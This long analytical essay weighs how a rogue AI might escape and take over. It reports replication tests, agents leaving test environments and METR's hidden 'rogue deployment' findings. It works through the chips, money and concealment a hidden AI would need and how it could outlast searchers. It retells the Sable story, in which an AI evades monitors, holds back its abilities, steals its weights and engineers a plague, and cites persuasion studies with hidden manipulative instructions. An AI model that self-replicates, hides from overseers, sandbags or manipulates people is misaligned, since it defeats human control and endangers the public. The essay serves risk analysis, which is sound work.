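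Newer models can do the task that was hardest for the 2025 models, at least in a laboratory. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether models could break into a remote computer, copy an AI model onto it and start a working replica that would do the same to the next machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. An Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters also succeeded in 33%, compared with between 6% and 19% for an older Alibaba model more than four times as large.

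Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also cites Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the results might look far less frightening in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring.

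Both could be right, because a rogue AI wouldn't need to get into well-monitored companies if enough poorly guarded machines were available elsewhere. Anthropic has since tested models on such machines, cheap internet-connected gadgets like smart appliances. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security. Anthropic expected small models to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

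Anthropic also expected such systems to spread slowly and to depend on widely available, relatively insecure hardware. But it warned that a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", and ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) opened with that warning. There would be no central switch to turn it off, and unlike ordinary malware, the AI could work out how to deal with an unfamiliar device.

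### Chips, electricity and distance

Gadgets are plentiful, but a leading model won't fit on one. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 5-terabyte model in the example needs at least 63 of them. Eight servers with eight chips each would be enough. The 64 chips would draw about 45 kilowatts before cooling, roughly the average use of three dozen American homes, which is too little to reveal the installation.

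It could also run quite a few copies. Suppose the model uses a quarter of its parameters for each token and the chips reach 20% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 5 × 10^12 operations, so the installation produces:

64 × 10^15 × 0.2 ÷ (5 × 10^12) ≈ 2,600 tokens a second

At ten tokens a second each, that is about 260 copies.

Spreading the same model across home computers would slow it almost to a halt. A good gaming card has about 24 gigabytes of memory, so the AI would need more than 200 of them, and each token has to pass through every card in turn. If each hop across the internet takes 50 milliseconds, a single token takes more than ten seconds. A person thinks at about eight tokens a second by the measure Epoch AI used to count digital workers. Placing the eight servers in eight different cities would still limit each copy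 to about 2.5 tokens a second. Many copies can use the chain at once, so total output falls less than the speed of each copy, and engineers have ways to produce several tokens per pass. Still, an AI that scatters its hardware to avoid capture loses much of the thinking speed that takeover stories rely on.

A smaller model avoids most of these problems and might still do damage. *Small models, big threats*, a January 2026 analysis, estimated the computing power needed for several harmful campaigns that use AI. Ten V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, would exceed its upper estimate for every campaign. Second-hand, they would cost thousands of dollars in total and together be about as fast as one H100. But the analysis notes that nobody has fully proved that models small enough for such hardware could carry out the campaigns. Doing harm also takes much less than gaining control that people can't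 reverse.

### Earning a living

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the 64 chips cost about $1.7 million a year, or around $6,500 for each of the 260 copies. A copy would more than cover that cost if, over the year, it did one month's worth of a software engineer's work at American wages.

A rogue AI couldn't charge those wages for long, though, because customers could hire a similar or better model from a legitimate company. Competition would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the chips, and a rogue AI would have higher costs than its rivals because it would pay more for hardware and have to stay hidden. So as AI in general gets better at paid work, a rogue AI can earn less from doing it honestly.

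An AI that made money through crime wouldn't have to compete with legitimate businesses, but its victims would complain, and banks and police would trace the money. Some skeptics think the AI would be easier to stop when it spent the money than when it stole it. They say preventing every online fraud is very hard, but only certain businesses sell or rent large amounts of AI hardware, and governments could require those businesses to check their customers. Rent is also due every month, and each payment gives investigators another chance to find the AI.

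People who take rogue replication more seriously answer that AI chips are already spread across many countries and owners, and that checks on buyers are uneven. A government that tightened its own rules would still depend on others to do the same. They usually claim only that it would be hard to keep a rogue AI from getting any chips, not that it could get a large share of the world's supply.

Payments by AI agents are also becoming more common. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyze data. As this becomes normal, banks will have less reason to be suspicious of a customer just because it is a machine.

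Even a profitable rogue AI would have to grow very fast just to keep its share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. At those rates, a rogue AI that added 10% to its hardware every month would roughly triple its computing power in a year, which would keep its share about the same but leave it further behind OpenAI.

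Faster growth would change this. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, projected that the world's stock would rise from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027, which would put it near 40 million at the end of 2026. If the stock kept tripling every year, a rogue AI that started with 64 chips and grew by 50% a month would reach 1% of it in a little over two years. But 1% of even today's 40 million is 400,000 chips, which would draw 280 megawatts.

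An operation that size is hard to conceal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing power of five leading developers from financial filings, other analysts' figures and what the developers disclose about their power capacity. A hidden operator would disclose nothing, but it would still need a grid connection, a building and a chip supplier, all of which involve people who keep records. Much of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading laboratories, but other firms already use most of it for work such as recommender systems and biology, and they would notice if that work stopped.

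### Surviving a search

Whether a rogue AI lasts depends on whether it spreads faster than people remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that searchers take three months on average to find a hideout, and that the AI uses each hideout to set up a new one every two months on average. Each hideout then leads to an average of 1.5 others before searchers find it, so the population tends to grow. A single first hideout still has a two-in-three chance of dying out along with all its descendants, because searchers may find it before the AI has spread. If the AI starts with ten independent hideouts, the chance that all ten lines die out is below 2%. If searchers cut their average time to six weeks, each hideout leads to an average of only 0.75 others, and the population eventually disappears no matter how large it was.

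The speed of the first response therefore matters a great deal, and so does whether the copies are really independent. Copies of one model are likely to have the same habits, so whatever gives one away may help investigators find the rest. The copies could operate as separate groups with different methods. Governments have found human insurgencies and hacker networks organized this way very hard to eliminate. But separate groups can't easily pool their chips for a large job, and investigators might intercept any message between them.

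Even ordinary, unintelligent malware can be persistent. The Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, and within months a coalition of companies had blocked most of its contact with its makers. Years later it was still on hundreds of thousands of computers, though it did very little there. An AI would be harder to block because it could adapt. But it would also use far more memory and electricity than a worm, so a machine's owner could notice it more easily.

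*How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) reports that the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, examined three drastic measures against an AI that nobody can simply switch off. One was to build another AI to hunt down and destroy the first.

### Breaking out and staying out

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments without permission, and METR documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These disclosures weaken any argument that a model would never try to escape, or would do so only if told to. But the agents in the best-known cases were trying to cheat on tasks, not to set up an independent existence, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether such agents could keep paying for hardware while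 people searched for them.

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut distinguishes such incidents from full escape. He calls full escape and insider infiltration still hypothetical, though he thinks both may be close.

An AI might do better by staying in its developer's data center. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies, and found that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Agents hidden in the data center have excellent chips, fast connections and no rent to pay, but they are also within reach of the people best able to find them and turn them off. A model that fails every replication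 test could still be dangerous there, because it needs only the access its developer has already given it.

### Enough computing power to matter

Suppose a rogue AI does escape and keeps 1,000 H100s running, about sixteen times the minimum for the model in the example. The chips can run around 4,000 copies, as many workers as a fair-sized company has, and draw 700 kilowatts before cooling. Together the copies produce about 3.5 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI produced 19 trillion a day in October 2025, more than 5,000 times as many.

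The AI also couldn't easily make itself much smarter. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 H100s nearly eight years at 40% of their top speed, and longer if slow connections linked them. The AI could adjust its existing weights with far less computation, or wait for someone to publish a better model, but then everyone else would have that model too. Making its own chips without people would require an industrial economy.

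Four thousand tireless workers could still commit a lot of fraud or find allies with more resources. A rogue AI of this size would therefore be a serious criminal problem, and could perhaps lead to something worse. To take over, it would also need one of the other steps to go unusually well, such as winning over a government or inventing a weapon that a small group could make.

A rogue AI that kept improving might also catch up with the companies ahead of it if governments paused AI development for several years. Governments able to agree on such a pause could presumably also agree to restrict chip sales, which would hold the rogue AI back. But inspecting a few dozen enormous data centers is easier than finding every group of 64 chips, and a government that knew rogue AIs were still running might be less willing to pause its own AI development.

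## Working through people: the Sable story and the evidence on persuasion

A few thousand copies of an AI running on rented or stolen chips can write, talk and send payments, but they can't do physical work such as unloading a truck. In takeover stories, the AI usually gets people to do that work. A well-known recent example is the story of Sable, a fictional AI, told over three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky wrote the book with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded.

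### The Sable story

A company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, which has a humanlike long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. It reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when the book came out.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable's way of thinking changes so much within an hour that Galvanic's monitoring systems stop recognizing thoughts of escape. Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its constraints. It has no internet access, so it tries to influence its own future training by repeating certain thoughts while it solves problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage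 in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

Galvanic's engineers then complete the escape without knowing it. Pleased with the results, they train the model on its own work, which builds Sable's plan into every later copy. They sell access to large companies, which run copies on their own networks. The copies begin to coordinate and steal Sable's weights, perhaps with the help of a corporate spy. Sable gets 2,000 chips of its own through some mixture of theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing time. Renting that many at $3 an hour per chip would cost about $53 million a year, and Sable's victims bear that cost.

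Sable tampers with a smaller model, Sable-mini, before Galvanic releases it to the public. Over the next two months it befriends lonely people, runs social media accounts through human stand-ins and swindles the vulnerable. It earns wages by posing as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video to attend job interviews. It influences lobbyists and gives criminal groups sophisticated tools. A human go-between sets up advanced robots for it in a remote barn. To get into biology laboratories, it bribes researchers, funds questionable labs abroad and promotes laboratory automation.

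Three months later, Sable worries mainly that someone will build a rival AI. It sabotages several competitors but can't reach some military laboratories, whose networks have no outside connection. It decides to weaken humanity while preserving the industry it still needs. A specialized version of Sable designs a disease. A researcher following his AI's suggestion produces it, believing he is making a cure, and it escapes from his institute. The disease has spread around the world by the time anyone understands it.

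People then turn to Sable-mini for treatment and give it every available chip. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and nobody resists automation anymore because there are so many jobs to fill. Factories build humanoid robots as more people die. Sable doesn't become a superintelligence until three years after its night of mathematics, and it depends on human workers until then.

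Some of these people take bribes or give in to threats, but many of the most important ones do nothing unusual. The engineers train and sell a product, the customers install it, and the patients ask it for help. The story therefore depends more on Sable being a popular product than on its ability to recruit accomplices.

### Gaps in the story and the authors' answers

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) argues that people could have stopped Sable at the obstacles it gets past. Researchers could have taken its unreadable new way of thinking as a warning. Galvanic could have guarded its weights better, and the laboratories could have tightened their security. Cheap language models could have scanned Sable's emails and memories for signs of malice. Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly incurious. Hundreds of companies adopt Sable uncritically,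 intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI during a years-long plague.

That last complaint has become stronger since Kraus made it. After the escapes and break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026, anyone investigating a strange cyberattack has an obvious reason to consider whether an AI was responsible. Suspicion might not be enough, though. In the story, police arrest the researcher, who tells them that an AI suggested the project, but in the logs his AI repeatedly warns him against it.

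Yudkowsky and Soares answer such objections on the book's website. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* they agree that a paranoid enough company would see the warning signs and shut Sable down. It might then try three other clever plans and still see the warning signs. They say a company careful enough to avoid disaster would then give up altogether rather than keep looking for a cleverer idea that made the signs stop. They also address whether the world would be better prepared if the story started later, and their short answer is "We can hope so."

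*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the authors wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. In the book, they say the details of the plot are speculative and only the ending is a prediction, in the same way that someone playing a strong chess engine can foresee losing but not the engine's moves.

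If the comparison with chess is right, criticizing single steps achieves little, because an AI that finds one path blocked will take another. Timothy B. Lee disputes the comparison in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Lee also doubts that any mind, however intelligent, could reliably steer an election or predict a battle. He notes that the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the mathematicians who broke German codes made Roosevelt and Churchill more powerful but didn't gain political power themselves. That example is weak, since none of those scientists was trying to seize power.

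Lee's better point is that a person can hold their own against a chess engine by consulting another copy of it. So the contest would be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Kraus reports the authors' reply that people wouldn't know how to keep the other AIs on their side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. Sable's plans partly reflect Lee's point, since it spends much of its effort stopping competitors.

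Another dispute is over how suddenly Sable becomes dangerous. In *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk magazine in September 2025, Clara Collier argues that the authors need a sharp jump in ability between Sable and earlier systems, because if AI improves gradually, people will see weaker systems misbehave and will learn from it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on fast progress, and she disagreed. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* lists other reviewers who noticed the same assumption.

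Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He points out that the authors deliberately wrote Sable so that it can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost control. Sable also uses no nanotechnology before then. Harms expects people to notice warning signs, as developers already do, but thinks they may not react strongly enough. He adds that experience with an AI too weak to take over differs from experience with one that can.

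In the discussion below his essay, Collier withdrew some of her wording but kept her main objection, which was that Sable gains both the desire to escape and a workable plan overnight. One reply was that Sable has the same general abilities as earlier models, only stronger. Collier asked why, in that case, people couldn't use what they had learned from earlier models to contain Sable. Another reply suggested that previous runs of Sable had probably had the same thoughts but weren't capable enough to act on them. Collier also denied that there is some level of intelligence at which a system can take over the world, because the outcome depends on what people and other AIs do. She suspected that bioengineering, persuasion and prediction all have limits that intelligence alone can't remove.

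AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story in 40 minutes, supports Harms on one point. Its Sable is closer to today's language models, thinking in words and running as many separate copies, and the channel's makers argue that a dangerous situation may not need any breakthrough in design. But Collier's question gets harder to answer the more Sable resembles its predecessors, because weaker models would presumably have tried to manipulate people too, and some would have failed in public. There has already been at least one such attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which a model used fake accounts to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

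### Conquerors with few soldiers

Like the rogue AI in Lee's objection, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers of the sixteenth century started out poor. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small forces have sometimes conquered large parts of the world quickly, with only modest advantages over the people they defeated.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés won allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the inhabitants drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. Smallpox then swept the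 country, killing people on every side. Cortés made his final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a devastating plague. He seized the emperor at what was supposed to be a peaceful meeting, then governed through puppet rulers. Spanish control wasn't complete until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque had more help from home. With about a thousand soldiers at a time, he captured several strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, although he failed to take Aden. In several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did.

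Technology explains part of this success. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. For AI, he suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are really in charge.

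Critics replied that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Afonso's case supports him, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But Afonso wanted only ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire. The two conquerors who brought down whole states both arrived during or shortly before an epidemic. Kokotajlo therefore has a good case that a small force can win by turning its enemies against each other, but a weaker case that it can do so in a healthy and stable society.

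The conquests weren't secret, either. The Aztecs knew where Cortés was from early on and could probably have destroyed his 500 men, but their ruler chose to receive him. These precedents show how a visible newcomer can survive if its hosts misjudge it or hope to use it against a rival. Human governments might make the same mistake with an AI. But relying on that mistake is a different plan from hiding in a barn, and it requires an AI that powerful people already want to deal with.

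The conquerors could fight beside their allies and guard their hostage themselves, but an AI without robots would have to trust its allies with every physical task, including protecting its own computers.

### Stalin's rise

Another precedent came up in an online discussion between two people who agreed that AI takeover was possible but disagreed about how hard it would be. One pointed out that Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence and charisma, and asked why an AI couldn't do something similar. People say they would shut down an AI if they caught it seeking power in bad ways, but they could equally have said they would jail Stalin.

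The other replied that Stalin was willing to wait a long time. He already held a powerful office, General Secretary of the Communist Party, and used it to gather loyal supporters. He made and broke alliances when it suited him, and relied on large-scale violence only later. He didn't have to build an economy, and others, such as Leon Trotsky, had handled the logistics of the civil war. The person replying expected a successful AI takeover to look much like this, and added that in most successful coups, one group convinces everyone else that it is now the one to obey, and there is little fighting.

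The dates fit that account. Stalin became General Secretary in 1922 and had defeated his main rivals by the end of the decade. Lenin saw the danger early and, before his death in 1924, dictated a letter recommending Stalin's removal. Party leaders discussed it and kept Stalin in office, partly because they were more worried about one another.

So a mind without special force can gain control of a state, but it needs an official position and several years. An AI might get the position if a government or company gave it real authority. Waiting is riskier for an AI than it was for Stalin, because developers regularly replace their models with better ones. A patient AI would have to make sure its successors shared its goals, or act before they arrived. Sable faces the same problem and moves within months, so it can't take the slow, legal route that worked for Stalin.

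### Changing an opinion

Much of Sable's influence comes from text conversations with strangers, whereas Stalin knew his colleagues personally for years. Researchers can test influence through text directly. The results bear on Fodor's doubt that an AI could learn to manipulate people, though changing someone's opinion is a much smaller feat than getting them to do a job or keep a secret.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it in text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

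The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

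| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 to 14 points |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI. Its advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did.

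In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either the AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that needed lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people. With 4,000 copies, it could give each of 4,000 helpers a full-time handler, which no human spy agency can do. Nobody has tested how much influence that kind of attention would have.

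In the closest test, covert persuasion by AI had little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Others had one conversation in which the AI argued openly. The eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation by 21. On a standardized index of three questions, the gap was smaller, about tenfold, and the covert effect was only 0.034 standard deviations. The researchers found no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time, and they compare it to the small effect of campaign advertisements.

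The two studies are consistent if persuasion depends on the volume of argument. A chatbot that has to hide its campaign would then lose most of its persuasive power, because it can't present 37 claims about basic income to someone who asked for a recipe.

But an AI planning a takeover needs to hide its purpose, though it can often argue openly for a particular choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues that comes closer to this situation. In the experiment, 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted participants' preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions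 and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

People were easier to persuade about fitness trackers than about economic policy, probably because they cared less about which tracker they bought. This weakens the friction argument, because many of the decisions a hidden AI would want to influence are also ones people don't care much about. A purchasing manager choosing between two software suppliers, for example, may have no strong opinion to overcome.

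Deception is also vulnerable to correction in a way that honest argument isn't. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for it or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted it more when it was promoting the theory. But a later correction reversed the increase. The AI's arguments for the theory also had little effect on the practice social media posts participants wrote, so the new believers did little to spread it. A movement that an AI built on false claims could shrink quickly once people exposed those claims.

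There is much less evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli finds none, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. The UK AI Security Institute lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand their recruiting, but says these examples don't show how well it works. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into influence. Participants in the experiments had agreed to read for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues say that this attention is difficult to get elsewhere, and that platforms may keep AI systems from reaching their targets.

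### Buying a task

An AI with money doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because people do all sorts of work for customers they know nothing about. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. Jeff Whatcott's *Rentahuman.ai is a stunt, but the architecture is real* (2026) gives examples such as picking up a package, photographing a building and holding a sign that reads "I am being paid by an AI."

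Whatcott reports that more than 400,000 people signed up within weeks. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports about 70,000, of whom only 13% took a further step after registering. The numbers may come from different dates. Both figures count people who offered to work, not completed jobs that an AI ordered. They do show that many people are willing to work for an AI that doesn't pretend to be human.

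The AI could also hire people under a human name, or get hired itself. Sable earns money by posing as remote freelancers, and people already use AI to do something similar. According to the UK AI Security Institute, groups linked to foreign states have used AI to build false identities and get jobs as IT workers in Western companies. Such a job comes with a salary and a login, which would both help an AI trying to expand.

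At $50 an errand, a million dollars would buy 20,000 errands. Combining them into something useful would be harder. An AI can't inspect a delivery itself, so it has to trust the worker or pay a second person to check. Workers on short jobs have little reason to learn about the project, and the AI can't tell them much about it. Workers can collect packages and take photographs in thousands of places at once, but installing a cooling system takes a trained crew that returns to the same site for weeks and wants to know what the building is for.

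An AI could also buy most of that skilled work from businesses through a front company. Contractors, machine shops and commercial laboratories take orders from strangers every day, though they also check credit, ask for permits, keep records and sometimes refuse. An AI could get quite far with ordinary-looking orders, but to get a rare machine or a controlled material it would have to go through suppliers who know nearly all of their customers. There is a separate dispute over how many workers a whole economy run by AIs would need.

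### Keeping a conspiracy secret

Some jobs can't be made to look ordinary. Someone who guards an illegal site for years or sabotages a rival's laboratory will understand that something is wrong, so the AI needs their silence as well as their work. None of the persuasion experiments measured whether an AI could get both from a person who knows that. Giving 21 pence to a children's charity costs very little and is nothing to be ashamed of.

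A plan gets much harder to keep secret as more people know about it. Suppose, to use a made-up number, that each of them has a 2% chance per year of telling someone who takes it seriously. A three-year plan then has about a 74% chance of staying secret if five people know, but only about 5% if fifty do. This calculation assumes the helpers act independently, which wouldn't quite be true, since members of a devoted group may all keep quiet and a single arrest may make them all talk.

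An AI would have some advantages as the leader of a conspiracy. It could talk to every member each day, notice when one began to waver, and keep them from learning one another's names. But a member could save those conversations as evidence. A member who lost faith and went to the authorities could expect gratitude and probably protection. To prevent this, the AI could use only money, threats, or promises about a future it might not survive to deliver. Its threats would be weaker than a gangster's unless other people were willing to carry them out.

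The obvious solution is to tell almost nobody, and Sable mostly does this. It uses an intermediary for the barn and a researcher who thinks he is curing diseases. Workers who don't know the plan can't betray it, but they also don't know to protect it, so they answer questions from the police, mention a strange job to their friends and stop when the work starts to look dangerous. The AI also has to invent a convincing reason for every task, and the reasons have to remain believable if two workers happen to meet and talk.

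## Building a nanofactory: the record of diamond mechanosynthesis

Sable depends on human workers for years. In an older and better-known story, from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, *AGI ruin*, the AI needs only one helper. It has internet access and orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into a tiny factory, which builds machines that Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and air, drift around the world, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

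Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could kill everyone. He means that an AI could do at least this well and might find a better plan that people can't foresee, not that it would use this one. He claims more generally that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonable channel for influencing the world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. He uses nanotechnology as his example because others have analyzed its physical capabilities in detail.

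The plan needs no supply chains, robots or armies, and self-replicating machines would let the AI outlast its human workers. It therefore avoids most of the friction in other takeover stories, and the remaining friction is in inventing the machines. The analyses Yudkowsky relies on describe what finished nanomachines could do. Whether anyone can build the first one starting from today's laboratories, and how quickly, is a separate question. Scientists have already made some attempts.

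### Placing atoms by force

A chemist normally makes a substance by mixing ingredients and letting their molecules collide at random. Under the right conditions this makes a lot of it, but the chemist can't choose where each atom goes. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive fragment on the end of a tool, presses it against a chosen spot until a chemical bond forms, and pulls the tool away. Repeating this would build an object a few atoms at a time.

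The engineer Eric Drexler, who first championed the idea, imagined nanofactories that would use many such tools to build almost anything, including more nanofactories. They would have to copy themselves to be of much use. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so a single tool that placed two atoms every second would need about 800 trillion years to build a gram of diamond. If the machines could copy themselves, fifty doublings would turn one into about a thousand trillion.

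Drexler's followers favored diamond and similar materials for their stiffness, because a tool that shakes by the width of an atom will put its load in the wrong place. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but nanotechnology enthusiasts use it more loosely for any very stiff solid with strong bonds.

### The Nanofactory Collaboration

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated how far anyone had got with such machines. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble complex structures under computer control, run many tools in parallel, and then build a nanofactory that could copy itself. They expected to complete the first three stages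 by 2023 and have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

As far as titotal could tell, every paper on the collaboration's publication list was theoretical. One typical paper is about a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is made of small carbon cages, with two germanium or silicon atoms that hold the pair. The hard part is getting the tool to release the pair, and titotal compares the process to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

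The researchers calculated the energy at each stage with density functional theory, a standard approximation for the behavior of electrons. They found that the tool was stable by itself, but that two tools would fuse if they touched, and that a tool that brushed against another's hydrogen atoms would pick them up and become useless. A factory would therefore have to keep thousands of tools apart while they worked.

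The carbon pair bonds readily to the diamond because doing so lowers the energy by about 3 electronvolts. For comparison, breaking a strong chemical bond usually takes between 3 and 6 electronvolts. To withdraw the tool and leave the carbon behind, the machine must then overcome a barrier of about 5 electronvolts, which it can do by pulling. But it takes less energy to pull the carbon back off the surface and undo the placement, and the machine cannot directly control which bonds break.

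The researchers also simulated the atoms' movements. The germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind 80% of the time, and the silicon tool failed every time. They thought the germanium tool was good enough for a proof of concept, though not for manufacturing. A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool succeeded every time, so its predicted success rate rose from 20% to 100% without any experiment on real diamond. The new result surprised titotal, because the carbon ended up in the higher-energy position. A reader suggested that the first calculation had neglected the atoms' vibrations, which can make a higher-energy result more likely.

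### Ten months with a real diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team in the collaboration. He had publicly criticized the whole approach in 2004, but he approved of the attempt to test it and joined. His group started work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with only a few blurry images of the surface.

Moriarty explained to titotal what had gone wrong. The microscope scans the surface with a fine tip, and the end of the tip often loses its shape. On silicon, a pulse of voltage or a gentle push into the surface usually restores it. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare, while silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C. Without a clear image, the team couldn't tell whether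 an attempt to place carbon had worked.

The group switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch made of surface atoms, but did not deposit any carbon. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. Researchers had spent years calculating the best tool for diamond, but the project stopped because of a problem with the microscope that those calculations did not address.

This is good evidence that theory can miss a practical obstacle. It is weaker evidence about how hard mechanosynthesis is in general, because the collaboration had much less money than it wanted and its only experimental team spent less than a year on diamond.

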